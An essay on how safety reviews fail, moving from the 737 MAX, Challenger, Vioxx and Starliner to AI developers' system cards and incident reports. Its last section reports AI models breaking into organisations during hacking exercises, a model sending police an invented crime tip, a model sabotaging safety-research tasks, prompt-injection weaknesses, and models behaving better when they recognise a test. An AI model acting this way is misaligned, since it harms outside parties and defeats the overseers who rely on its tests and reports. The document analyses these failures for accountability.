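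An estimate of 15 crashes makes this decision look reckless, but the same estimate can be made to sound much milder. Suppose, using round numbers for easy arithmetic, that the fleet would eventually have 5,000 aircraft, each flying for 30 years. That is 150,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Only about 350 aircraft were flying that winter. They would have flown for about 117 aircraft-years in the four months between the directive and the second crash, so the chance of a crash in that time would have been about 1.2%.

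The fleet's record already gave a reason to doubt the 1.2%, though an official who saw only that figure might reasonably have decided to wait for the software. Boeing had delivered fewer than 250 of these aircraft in the about 17 months before the first crash, so the fleet had flown for fewer than 200 aircraft-years. If the true rate were one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash that early would have been less than 2%. Boeing could have been very unlucky, but it was at least as natural to suspect that the estimated rate was too low.

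The directive should have made another crash less likely, since pilots now had instructions. How much less likely depended on how many crews would recognise the fault and recover in time, and Boeing's original approval had already relied on an optimistic assumption about that. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready.

### Safety work that can't find the problem

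Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident than they should be, given how well it can reveal real problems. "Probative" means able to prove something. They distinguish this from not doing the work at all. People may notice that an inspection was skipped, but a useless inspection is harder to notice because it still produces a certificate.

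GS Yuasa, which made the batteries for another Boeing aircraft, the 787, used CT scans to check each one for debris and for wrinkles in the windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. After two batteries failed in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. A battery with either defect was therefore about as likely to pass as a sound one.

GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through one cell of a battery in 2006, to see whether a short circuit would spread. It didn't, and the company concluded from this one documented test that a fault in one cell would not spread or cause a fire. Thales, which designed the battery system, used that conclusion in its own risk analysis. Boeing used Thales' analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. All three could have questioned the original test, but each new approval made its conclusion look better established.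 In both failures, which occurred within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, a short circuit spread from one cell to the others.

Sometimes a test reveals a problem and people explain it away. In April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was holding. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe. If the cement was sound, the pressure should have stayed low, but it rose. They attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which fluid outside the pipe was supposedly squeezing it, and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they passed the cement, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out that day and 11 people died.

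An Australian home insulation programme in which four installers died shows how two groups can each believe the other is doing the checking. In 2009 the government department in charge hired the consultants Minter Ellison to help it assess the risks. The department's staff later said they had relied on the consultants as experts, while the consultants said they had only run the process and that identifying the risks was the department's job. Staff had been worried about training and workplace safety before the risk workshops, but both topics were missing from the final list of risks.

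Rae and Alexander suggest that safety work often goes wrong in this way because it is supposed both to find out whether a product is safe and to show customers, managers and regulators that it is. When a project has a fixed schedule, the people doing the work can come to see a favourable result as success and a problem as an obstacle. They may then find it easier to believe that the test is faulty than that the product is.

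These causes are rightly offered only as hypotheses, because they come from a study of four well-documented failures and no successes. Such a study can't show how common the problem is or whether projects without accidents avoid it. It also identifies the problem by looking for safety work that left people's beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a safe product may rightly do that too. It is more useful to ask how likely the same result would have been if the product had been dangerous, and a reviewer can ask that before anyone gets hurt.

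### Are safety cases part of the problem?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks they should instead ask how the system could cause harm, then design those possibilities out. This is hard to do with a safety case written after the design is finished, because changes are expensive by then. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases made systems safer.

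The Nimrod fits her argument well. Its safety case started from the widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe, and Haddon-Cave concluded that producing the safety case had become a "tickbox" exercise.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod had a bad safety case, and that a bad example doesn't discredit the method. Tim Kelly, who helped develop a standard diagram notation for safety arguments, had warned in 2008 about "apologetic" safety cases, which excuse a design when it is too late to change it. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepted that bias was a danger but argued that reviewers could counter it by searching for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. This is easier with a written argument than with a set of certificates, because the reviewer can already see which claim depends on which piece of evidence.

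The 737 MAX gives some support to the defenders of safety cases. The FAA certified it mainly by checking compliance with detailed requirements, rather than by asking Boeing for a single safety case, and its reviewers missed the danger. A good safety case might have forced someone to write down that relying on a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots reacted within four seconds. Leveson could fairly answer that she wasn't recommending compliance checks either, and that a proper search for hazards would have revealed the same assumption.

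Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He recommended preparing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases" to remind their writers to look for danger. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his other criteria, including that they be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he was still warning about "paper safety" and about audits that check only whether people followed the process.

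A new name is unlikely to change much by itself. Rae and Alexander thought that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but agreed with Haddon-Cave that the wording of a task affects what people look for. An engineer asked to list the five most likely ways an aircraft could catch fire will probably search differently from one asked to show that it won't catch fire.

The disagreement is hard to settle with accident records. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and it has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But operators also changed their equipment and management after the fire, and such disasters were already rare. Some AI developers now plan to adopt safety cases, a method with a long history but little direct evidence of how much it helps.

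## Why can a vote pass when the people who know the problem object?

Many of the people who signed off on the Nimrod and the 737 MAX didn't know enough about the danger to object. But the day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, the engineers who knew most about its booster rockets spent about two hours explaining a danger to the responsible managers and recommended waiting. Four of the engineers' own managers then withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

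After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers questioned nearly everyone involved. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains evidence going back to the design of the boosters in the 1970s.

### Six waivers in a row

Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, stacking four steel segments in each. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against burning gas. In a 1977 pressure test, the joints opened slightly under load, although Thiokol's engineers had expected them to close. This gap could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. In a 1979 memo, engineers at Marshall called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

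NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that it couldn't count on the second ring, and the following March NASA headquarters waived the rule, less than a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials told the Commission that headquarters waived it so the flight could go ahead. The man who signed the waiver denied that this was the reason, and recalled that people in the programme considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had".

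Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it damaged one in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take. They later predicted that gas would erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers cited the difference as a safety margin at reviews, although it was only about 5%.

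In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that a primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum. It had never sealed, and the gas had begun to erode the backup. This ring came from a nozzle joint, not a joint between segments. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the prediction had failed for one kind of joint, NASA had reason to distrust it for the other.

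Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, NASA's term for a problem that staff must resolve or satisfactorily explain before the next flight. This was similar to a hold criterion, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. Each time, he judged that the latest damage was within the limits that earlier tests had shown to be acceptable. Neither Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

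In December 1985, staff at Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, requested closure of the O-ring problem, although he and his colleagues were still trying to solve it. When the Rogers Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had turned the request down, but that staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed. He said this was why the launch constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness reviews. That error can't be the whole explanation, because the main review took place on 15 January and the Commission dates the final "closed" entry to 23 January.

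### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch pad in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold and is slower to fill a gap. Engineer Roger Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol had tested this in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, the backup ring was likely to seal only within about the first fifth of a second after ignition.

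That evening the engineers presented their evidence by telephone to managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer. The rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when far more hot gas than usual had leaked past one of them.

Mulloy rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it, although he said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objections. The NASA managers had some technical arguments. Gas had got past rings on a launch at 75°F too, and rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Mulloy disliked inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and said this one might delay the launch until April. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold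 together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without polling the roughly ten engineers.

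Meanwhile Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, was still pressing the NASA managers there for a delay. He told them that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong.

When the call resumed, one of the four managers read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Both sides had muted their lines during the break, so the NASA managers hadn't heard the argument in Utah and took a decision by four people to be the whole company's position.

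### Having to prove that it would fail

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. In his experience, Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, his team was trying to prove that they weren't, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He didn't realize until several days later that the burden of proof had shifted. NASA's managers shifted it the same way 17 years later, when Columbia's engineers asked for photographs of the damaged wing.

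The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, showed how unreasonable this standard was. Five of the six relevant joints on Challenger's two boosters held, so an engineer who had "proved" that the cold would make the joints fail would have been wrong about most of them.

The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe, because nobody had launched in such conditions before. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division thought this meant no. Aldrich took it as a caution, since Rockwell's managers hadn't asked him to stop. Rockwell's statement would be enough to stop a launch under the cautious rule but not under the permissive one, so a speaker and listener using different rules can leave the same meeting with opposite ideas of what they agreed. The ice did not cause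 the accident. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

### What the launch officials never heard

Reinartz decided not to take the engineers' objection any higher. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy called Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from a rough sea, and didn't mention the O-rings. At five the next morning, they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been settled. Lucas saw the signed recommendation but didn't tell Aldrich or Moore, because he wasn't in their reporting chain. At nine, the Mission Management Team met and discussed the ice, but apparently not the O-rings.

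Mulloy defended not reporting the objection to Aldrich and Moore by saying that the matter belonged at his level, since no formal launch rule covered the temperature of the joints and the contractor now recommended launching. His account of NASA's reporting rules was more or less correct. But an objection that the contractor's managers withdraw after half an hour, against their engineers' advice, is very different from no objection at all, and Aldrich and Moore couldn't tell which had happened.

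Four senior officials, including Aldrich and Moore, told the Commission that they knew nothing about Thiokol's objections. Gene Thomas, the launch director, was certain he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit. Anyone in his position would want to believe that afterwards, and Moore and Aldrich did launch despite Rockwell's doubts about the ice. But a flat recommendation against launching, made by the company that built the boosters, would have been much harder to misunderstand than Rockwell's doubts.

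### The flights missing from the comparison

During the call, someone objected that gas had leaked on a warm day as well as a cold one. The managers were looking only at flights with damaged rings. Seven earlier flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures cover most of the range of the shuttle's earlier flights, so among these flights alone, the cold seems to make little difference.

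But a list of damaged flights can't show whether cold makes damage more likely. For that, the managers also needed to know how many flights at each temperature had come back undamaged:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The Rogers Commission counts 20 warm flights instead of 19, but it seems to have included one whose boosters were lost at sea, so nobody could inspect their O-rings.

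If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.4% (35 in 8,855). All four cold flights also came after early 1984, when Thiokol began testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. But 11 of the warm flights also came after that change, and only two of those had damage, so the leak tests can't account for the whole pattern.

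In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) fitted statistical models to the record of earlier flights and estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew, and about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is rough because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch, so the models have to assume that the trend in the earlier flights continued. But the flight data existed before the launch, so somebody at NASA or Thiokol could have made a similar estimate.

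NASA was reluctant to use such estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Thiokol's engineers had the temperatures too, but Boisjoly answered the point about the warm flight by comparing the soot on its joints with the thicker, blacker soot from the coldest flight. This was good evidence, but it was harder to convey over the telephone than "four out of four".

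### Drift or pressure?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the accident, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she described a pattern she called the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers notice a departure from what they expected, study it and decide that it is tolerable. When nothing terrible happens, they treat that level as normal and judge the next, slightly larger departure against it. The people involved needn't be reckless or dishonest. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes her finding that managers who seemed to have broken NASA's rules had in fact followed them.

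Other accounts put more weight on pressure. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Online Ethics Center says Lund changed his mind under pressure from NASA and his own company's management. Mason, however, told investigators that the NASA managers' remarks had made little difference to him. According to Aerossurance, a rumour that politicians had pushed for the launch was never proven.

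Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the last night. NASA flew 24 missions with a joint that some of its own engineers had rejected, and it is hard to believe that someone was pressuring them the whole time. On the last night, though, Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the cold as normal. Pressure looks like a better explanation for the half-hour in Utah, when their managers had to overrule an explicit objection to approve the launch.

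The two causes probably worked together. By 1986 Mulloy and Hardy had accepted damaged rings for so long that they may have seen a sudden refusal to fly as bad engineering, and they pushed back as they would have against any weak argument. Hardy insisted the questioning was no tougher than at many earlier reviews, and he may have been sincere. But Thiokol's managers had never before faced such questions about a decision *not* to fly.

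It matters which explanation is right because pressure and normalisation call for different remedies. A protected job and a direct line to Moore could have allowed an engineer to resist pressure, but they would not have prevented normalisation if he had spent years approving slightly more damage each time.

### What about the warnings that came to nothing?

Investigators pick their cases after a disaster, when hindsight makes the warning that proved correct stand out from all the others. NASA's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, summarises the Commission's view that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". But if the chance of a joint failure was 13%, there was an 87% chance that the joints would hold. If they had held, hardly anyone would know about the teleconference today, and those who did might think Thiokol's engineers had been too cautious.

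This objection is serious because nobody has counted the warnings that managers ignored without harm. In an invented example, engineers object before 100 out of 1,000 launches, and managers overrule them every time. Two of those 100 launches end in disaster, as do three of the other 900. An investigator who studies the five disasters will find two ignored warnings and may conclude that managers should always listen, because she won't see the 98 launches that went safely after managers ignored a warning.

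But the full record in this example doesn't show that the managers were right either. A launch was six times as dangerous when the engineers objected (2% compared with 0.33%), even though 98% of their objections proved unnecessary. A warning that is usually wrong can still be well worth acting on, depending on how much danger a hold would remove and what drawbacks it would have.

By Dalal and colleagues' estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the chance of catastrophe by about 11 percentage points. The wait was therefore worth it if losing the shuttle and its crew would be more than about nine times as bad as the delay, which is hard to dispute.

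This objection also deserved to be taken more seriously than most, because it came from people who rarely objected and stood to lose by objecting. Such a warning is much better evidence than one from somebody who objects every time. Boisjoly had worried about the joints for months, but he had accepted that the shuttle could keep flying in normal weather. His employer made its money from launches and normally argued that its boosters were ready.

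None of this shows how often overruled engineers turn out to be right. An organisation could find that out only by recording every objection, including those raised before successful launches.

### How groups lose what their members know

Laboratory experiments don't have this problem, because researchers set the task in advance and count every group, whether it succeeds or fails. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best when all the information was considered together. In some groups, every member received all the information. In others, the researchers divided up the best candidate's good points so that each member saw only a few.

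The members of a divided group could have pieced together all the information by telling each other what they had read. Instead, they mostly discussed facts they all already had, and usually chose a weaker candidate.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up at all is:

1 − 0.7ᵏ

where *k* is the number of people who know it. A fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to repeat and trust a fact more when others can confirm it, which widens the gap.

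Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of group decision-making, covering more than 3,000 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose members each held only part of the information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all of it.

These experiments don't describe the teleconference very well, because Boisjoly and Thompson repeatedly told everyone what they knew. They fit the Mission Management Team's meeting the next morning better, because most of its members had never heard of the 53°F recommendation and so couldn't ask about it. But the students had no reason to withhold anything, whereas Reinartz and Mulloy had deliberately handled the matter at their own level.

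Committee members who have useful evidence of their own may stop using it once they hear how others have voted. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained why in 1992. In a simple version, members vote one after another on whether a product is safe. Each has looked at different evidence and has a 70% chance of reaching the right view. They hear the earlier votes but not the reasons behind them.

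If the first two members vote for release, the third should join them even if her own evidence looks bad, because two favourable opinions outweigh one unfavourable one. But then the others can't tell from her vote what she saw, so the fourth member is in the same position, as is everyone after him. Each of the first two members has a 30% chance of being wrong, so there is a 9% chance that both are (0.3 × 0.3), in which case even a committee of 15 will be unanimously wrong. A 15–0 vote looks like overwhelming evidence to an outsider, but it reflects only what the first two members thought of their own evidence.

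The third problem arises when members have the same evidence to begin with. In the 18th century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority is more reliable than its members if each is right more often than not and they judge independently. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will produce a correct majority 84% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

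As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100%. In 2004 the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed that the limit is lower when all the jurors rely on the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of five, the limit is 80%.

The table compares these situations. A single member is right 70% of the time in all of them. In the third column, the 70% results from shared evidence that is misleading in one case out of five and an 83% chance that each member reads it correctly.

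| Members | Own evidence, voting at once | Own evidence, voting in turn | Same evidence | Everyone repeats one summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 84% | 80% | 70% |

When members vote one after another, a committee of five loses very little, but a committee of 15 loses most of the benefit of its size.

Unlike the voters in these models, members of real committees usually give reasons with their votes, so a later voter can judge the evidence for herself instead of counting earlier votes. Members also defer to rank, which the models leave out. When Mason told Lund to change hats, Lund was being told by his boss how to decide, rather than inferring from Mason's opinion that the joints were safe.

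Still, the models show what Thiokol's managers lost by leaving the engineers out of the decision. All four managers had seen the same presentation, so a fifth or sixth manager would have added little. Boisjoly had examined the sooty joints himself, and his vote would have added evidence that the managers knew only from his photographs.

### Seventeen votes to fifteen

A committee can see the evidence and discuss it in public, and its vote can still depend on who its members are. In February 2005, some months after Merck withdrew Vioxx, the FDA asked a panel of 32 advisers whether the drug could be sold again. The panel agreed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart problems but voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing sales.

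The New York Times then reported that ten of the advisers had consulted for, or had other ties to, companies that made drugs of this type. Without them, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against.

| Advisers | For Vioxx | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties to manufacturers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Without such ties | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| All | 17 | 15 | 53% |

If ties had nothing to do with votes, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. The money still may not have changed anyone's mind, because companies tend to hire doctors who already think well of their drugs, and a specialist who treats people in severe pain may have good reasons to want another option. But the result is worrying even if all ten voted honestly. Replacing two supporters with two opponents would have reversed it, so whoever chose the panel in effect chose the outcome, probably without intending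 to.

The question itself also left room for disagreement. The trials had largely settled whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, but more data wouldn't have settled whether some patients should be free to accept that risk, which was a judgement about values. Someone who hears only that experts voted for the drug could easily think they had found it safe. The vote didn't bind the FDA, and Merck never put Vioxx back on sale.

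### Starliner's launch and return

In 2024, NASA again had to decide how much weight to give to doubts about a spacecraft. Boeing had built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, as SpaceX was already doing. Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June. It partly lost its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station because of several faults in its propulsion system, but it regained control and docked. The flight was planned to last 8 to 14 days but lasted 93, while engineers tried to work out whether the astronauts could safely come home in Starliner.

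In February 2026, NASA published the results of an independent investigation it had commissioned, which describe trouble between leaders and staff both before and after the launch. More than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, 2026). The investigators also found that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the joint team (quoted in Roberto, 2026). An engineer with doubts could presumably tell which answer the leaders wanted.

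The disagreements became worse once Starliner was in orbit. NASA head Jared Isaacman acknowledged that the agency's wish to have two companies flying astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". According to The Space Review, he wrote in a letter to staff that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and had created a culture of mistrust. The investigators also described unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026).

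NASA also did not class the Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, until it released the report. Isaacman called the failure to do so from the beginning one of the agency's mistakes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

Yet NASA's decision about the return was the opposite of its decision to launch Challenger. After studying the flight data and testing thrusters on the ground, NASA sent Starliner home empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March. The cautious choice kept the astronauts in space for several extra months and embarrassed Boeing, but it helped that another capsule was available, so NASA didn't have to abandon the mission or the crew.

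Starliner landed in New Mexico without its crew. The landing doesn't show that the doubters were wrong, because they could think the risk was too high without expecting a crash. The public can't easily judge how high the risk was. NASA blacked out many details about the thruster failures in the published report, and Isaacman said in February 2026 that the root cause of the failures was still unknown.

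## What do AI developers' safety reports soften, omit or publish late?

An independent team carried out NASA's Starliner investigation, though NASA published it with parts blacked out. By contrast, most of what the public knows about AI models in testing comes from the companies that built them, through system cards, risk reports and incident accounts. In 2026 outsiders checked several of these documents, and Anthropic corrected some of its own.

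### From late system cards to late incident reports

In 2025 the usual complaint was that developers released models before their system cards. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its card on 25 February. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March but didn't publish a card until 16 April, and justified the delay by calling the first version experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and its card about six weeks later. People could therefore use each model for weeks before they could read anything in its card that might have put them off.

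Anthropic's system cards are now regular and very long. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the card for those models at 319 pages. But a developer can publish a long report on time and still leave out the latest evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the company started looking for break-ins by its own models only on 23 July. A strict cut-off, like the one in the Vioxx trial, would have excluded any break-ins it found. Anthropic seems to have made an exception, because a later system card refers to that report's discussion of the company's "increased uncertainty" after the incidents.

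Outside tests can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI could still find problems afterwards, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, so the delay exposed fewer people than it would have with a public model.

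The longest delays in 2026 involved incidents:

| What happened | When | Developer found out | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems | January | August | September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

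In all four cases, the developer took much longer to find the incident than to announce it. The difference was clearest with the false tip. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, to make up sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented sighting, which a spam filter caught.

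Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile account that draws on police and company statements, says Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only eight days. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to eliminate most of the rest.

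A report can also be too favourable even if nobody hid anything, because new evidence may emerge after people have relied on it for months. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 without considering the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It later found that it had run conversations there without its bioweapon filters (133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company thinks it very unlikely that this raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", and warns that there may be similar problems it doesn't know about.

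### Did Anthropic bury bad results for Mythos 5?

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, thinks Anthropic diluted unfavourable results in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by reporting them quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The two are configurations of one model, and Fable 5 is for general use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists three ways the model had become less safe: it was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks, it was worse at blocking prompt injections (hidden instructions, for example on a web page, meant to take control of an agent), and it handled the risk of self-harm less well.

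The complaint is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledges the decline in the card's opening summary, where a hurried reader is most likely to see it. Anthropic adds the reassurance that it largely dealt with such issues by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation on Anthropic's own website.

Anthropic and Simula may be describing different prompt-injection tests. In its summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and reports that it scored between them on safety tests for coding and computer use. Simula could fairly call that a decline, since Mythos 5 scored worse than one of the earlier models. But Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on an outside company's prompt-injection benchmark, so it is hard to support a general claim that it became easier to attack.

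The sevenfold increase, found in tests by the AISI, is the most worrying of the three. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Both statements could be true if Mythos 5 did much worse on one kind of task and about the same on the rest. The starting rate also matters, because a failure that rose from 0.1% to 0.7% would still be rare, while a rise from 10% to 70% would make Anthropic's summary indefensible. Simula's published overview gives the ratio but neither rate, so it omits the same kind of context that Simula wants from Anthropic.

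Simula also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It thought Anthropic was more open than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and whether they had seen test answers during training. Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results without its internal testing tools or settings that customers can't use, but this is common across the industry.

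Simula also criticised a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without telling the user, though Anthropic had disclosed this in the card. According to the card's list of changes, Anthropic later switched to a safeguard that sends such requests to one of its Opus models.

### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's result on self-harm depends on a safeguard that not every user gets, the system prompt on its website. Software companies can connect their own products directly to a Claude model without that prompt. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the model with and without the prompt and found that it handled harmful requests better with it. A reader who saw only the better result wouldn't know how the model behaves in other companies' products.

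Publishing both results also shows how much depends on the safeguards. In an invented example, two models give harmful answers equally often once their safeguards are on:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | If safeguards fail in 5% of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1% | 1.95% |
| Model B | 1.2% | 1% | 1.01% |

A small fault in the safeguards almost doubles the rate for Model A but barely changes it for Model B, so the committee should ask much harder questions about A's safeguards. If it saw only the middle column, it would treat the models as equally safe. Showing only the results without safeguards can also mislead, because Model A would look 20 times as dangerous as it is for most users.

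Safeguards also protect people only when they are switched on. They were off by mistake in the contractors' conversations, and Anthropic deliberately left them off in the hacking exercises that led to the break-ins so that it could measure its models' abilities. Anthropic later found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had objected to an earlier version of this claim in a letter to Anthropic, pointing out that nobody outside the company could test it while the logs were withheld (Casar, 2026). Anthropic has since published the transcript of the worst incident.

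### Tests on an earlier model, and models that recognise a test

Outside testers often receive a model while its developer is still training it. Further training can remove a fault they found or introduce a new one, so a card should state which version each result comes from. Even closely related models can differ a lot. Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises that had gone wrong, and in one of them Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Opus 5. Using Mythos 5's figure for its successor would have greatly overstated the rate.

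System cards can also include material from the wrong model or an outdated version of a report. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed changes to it. The company had removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. These errors were small, and Anthropic corrected them openly.

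A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of tasks that it takes to be real, but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *r* of the trials. Then:

misbehaviour seen in testing = (1 − *r*)*p*

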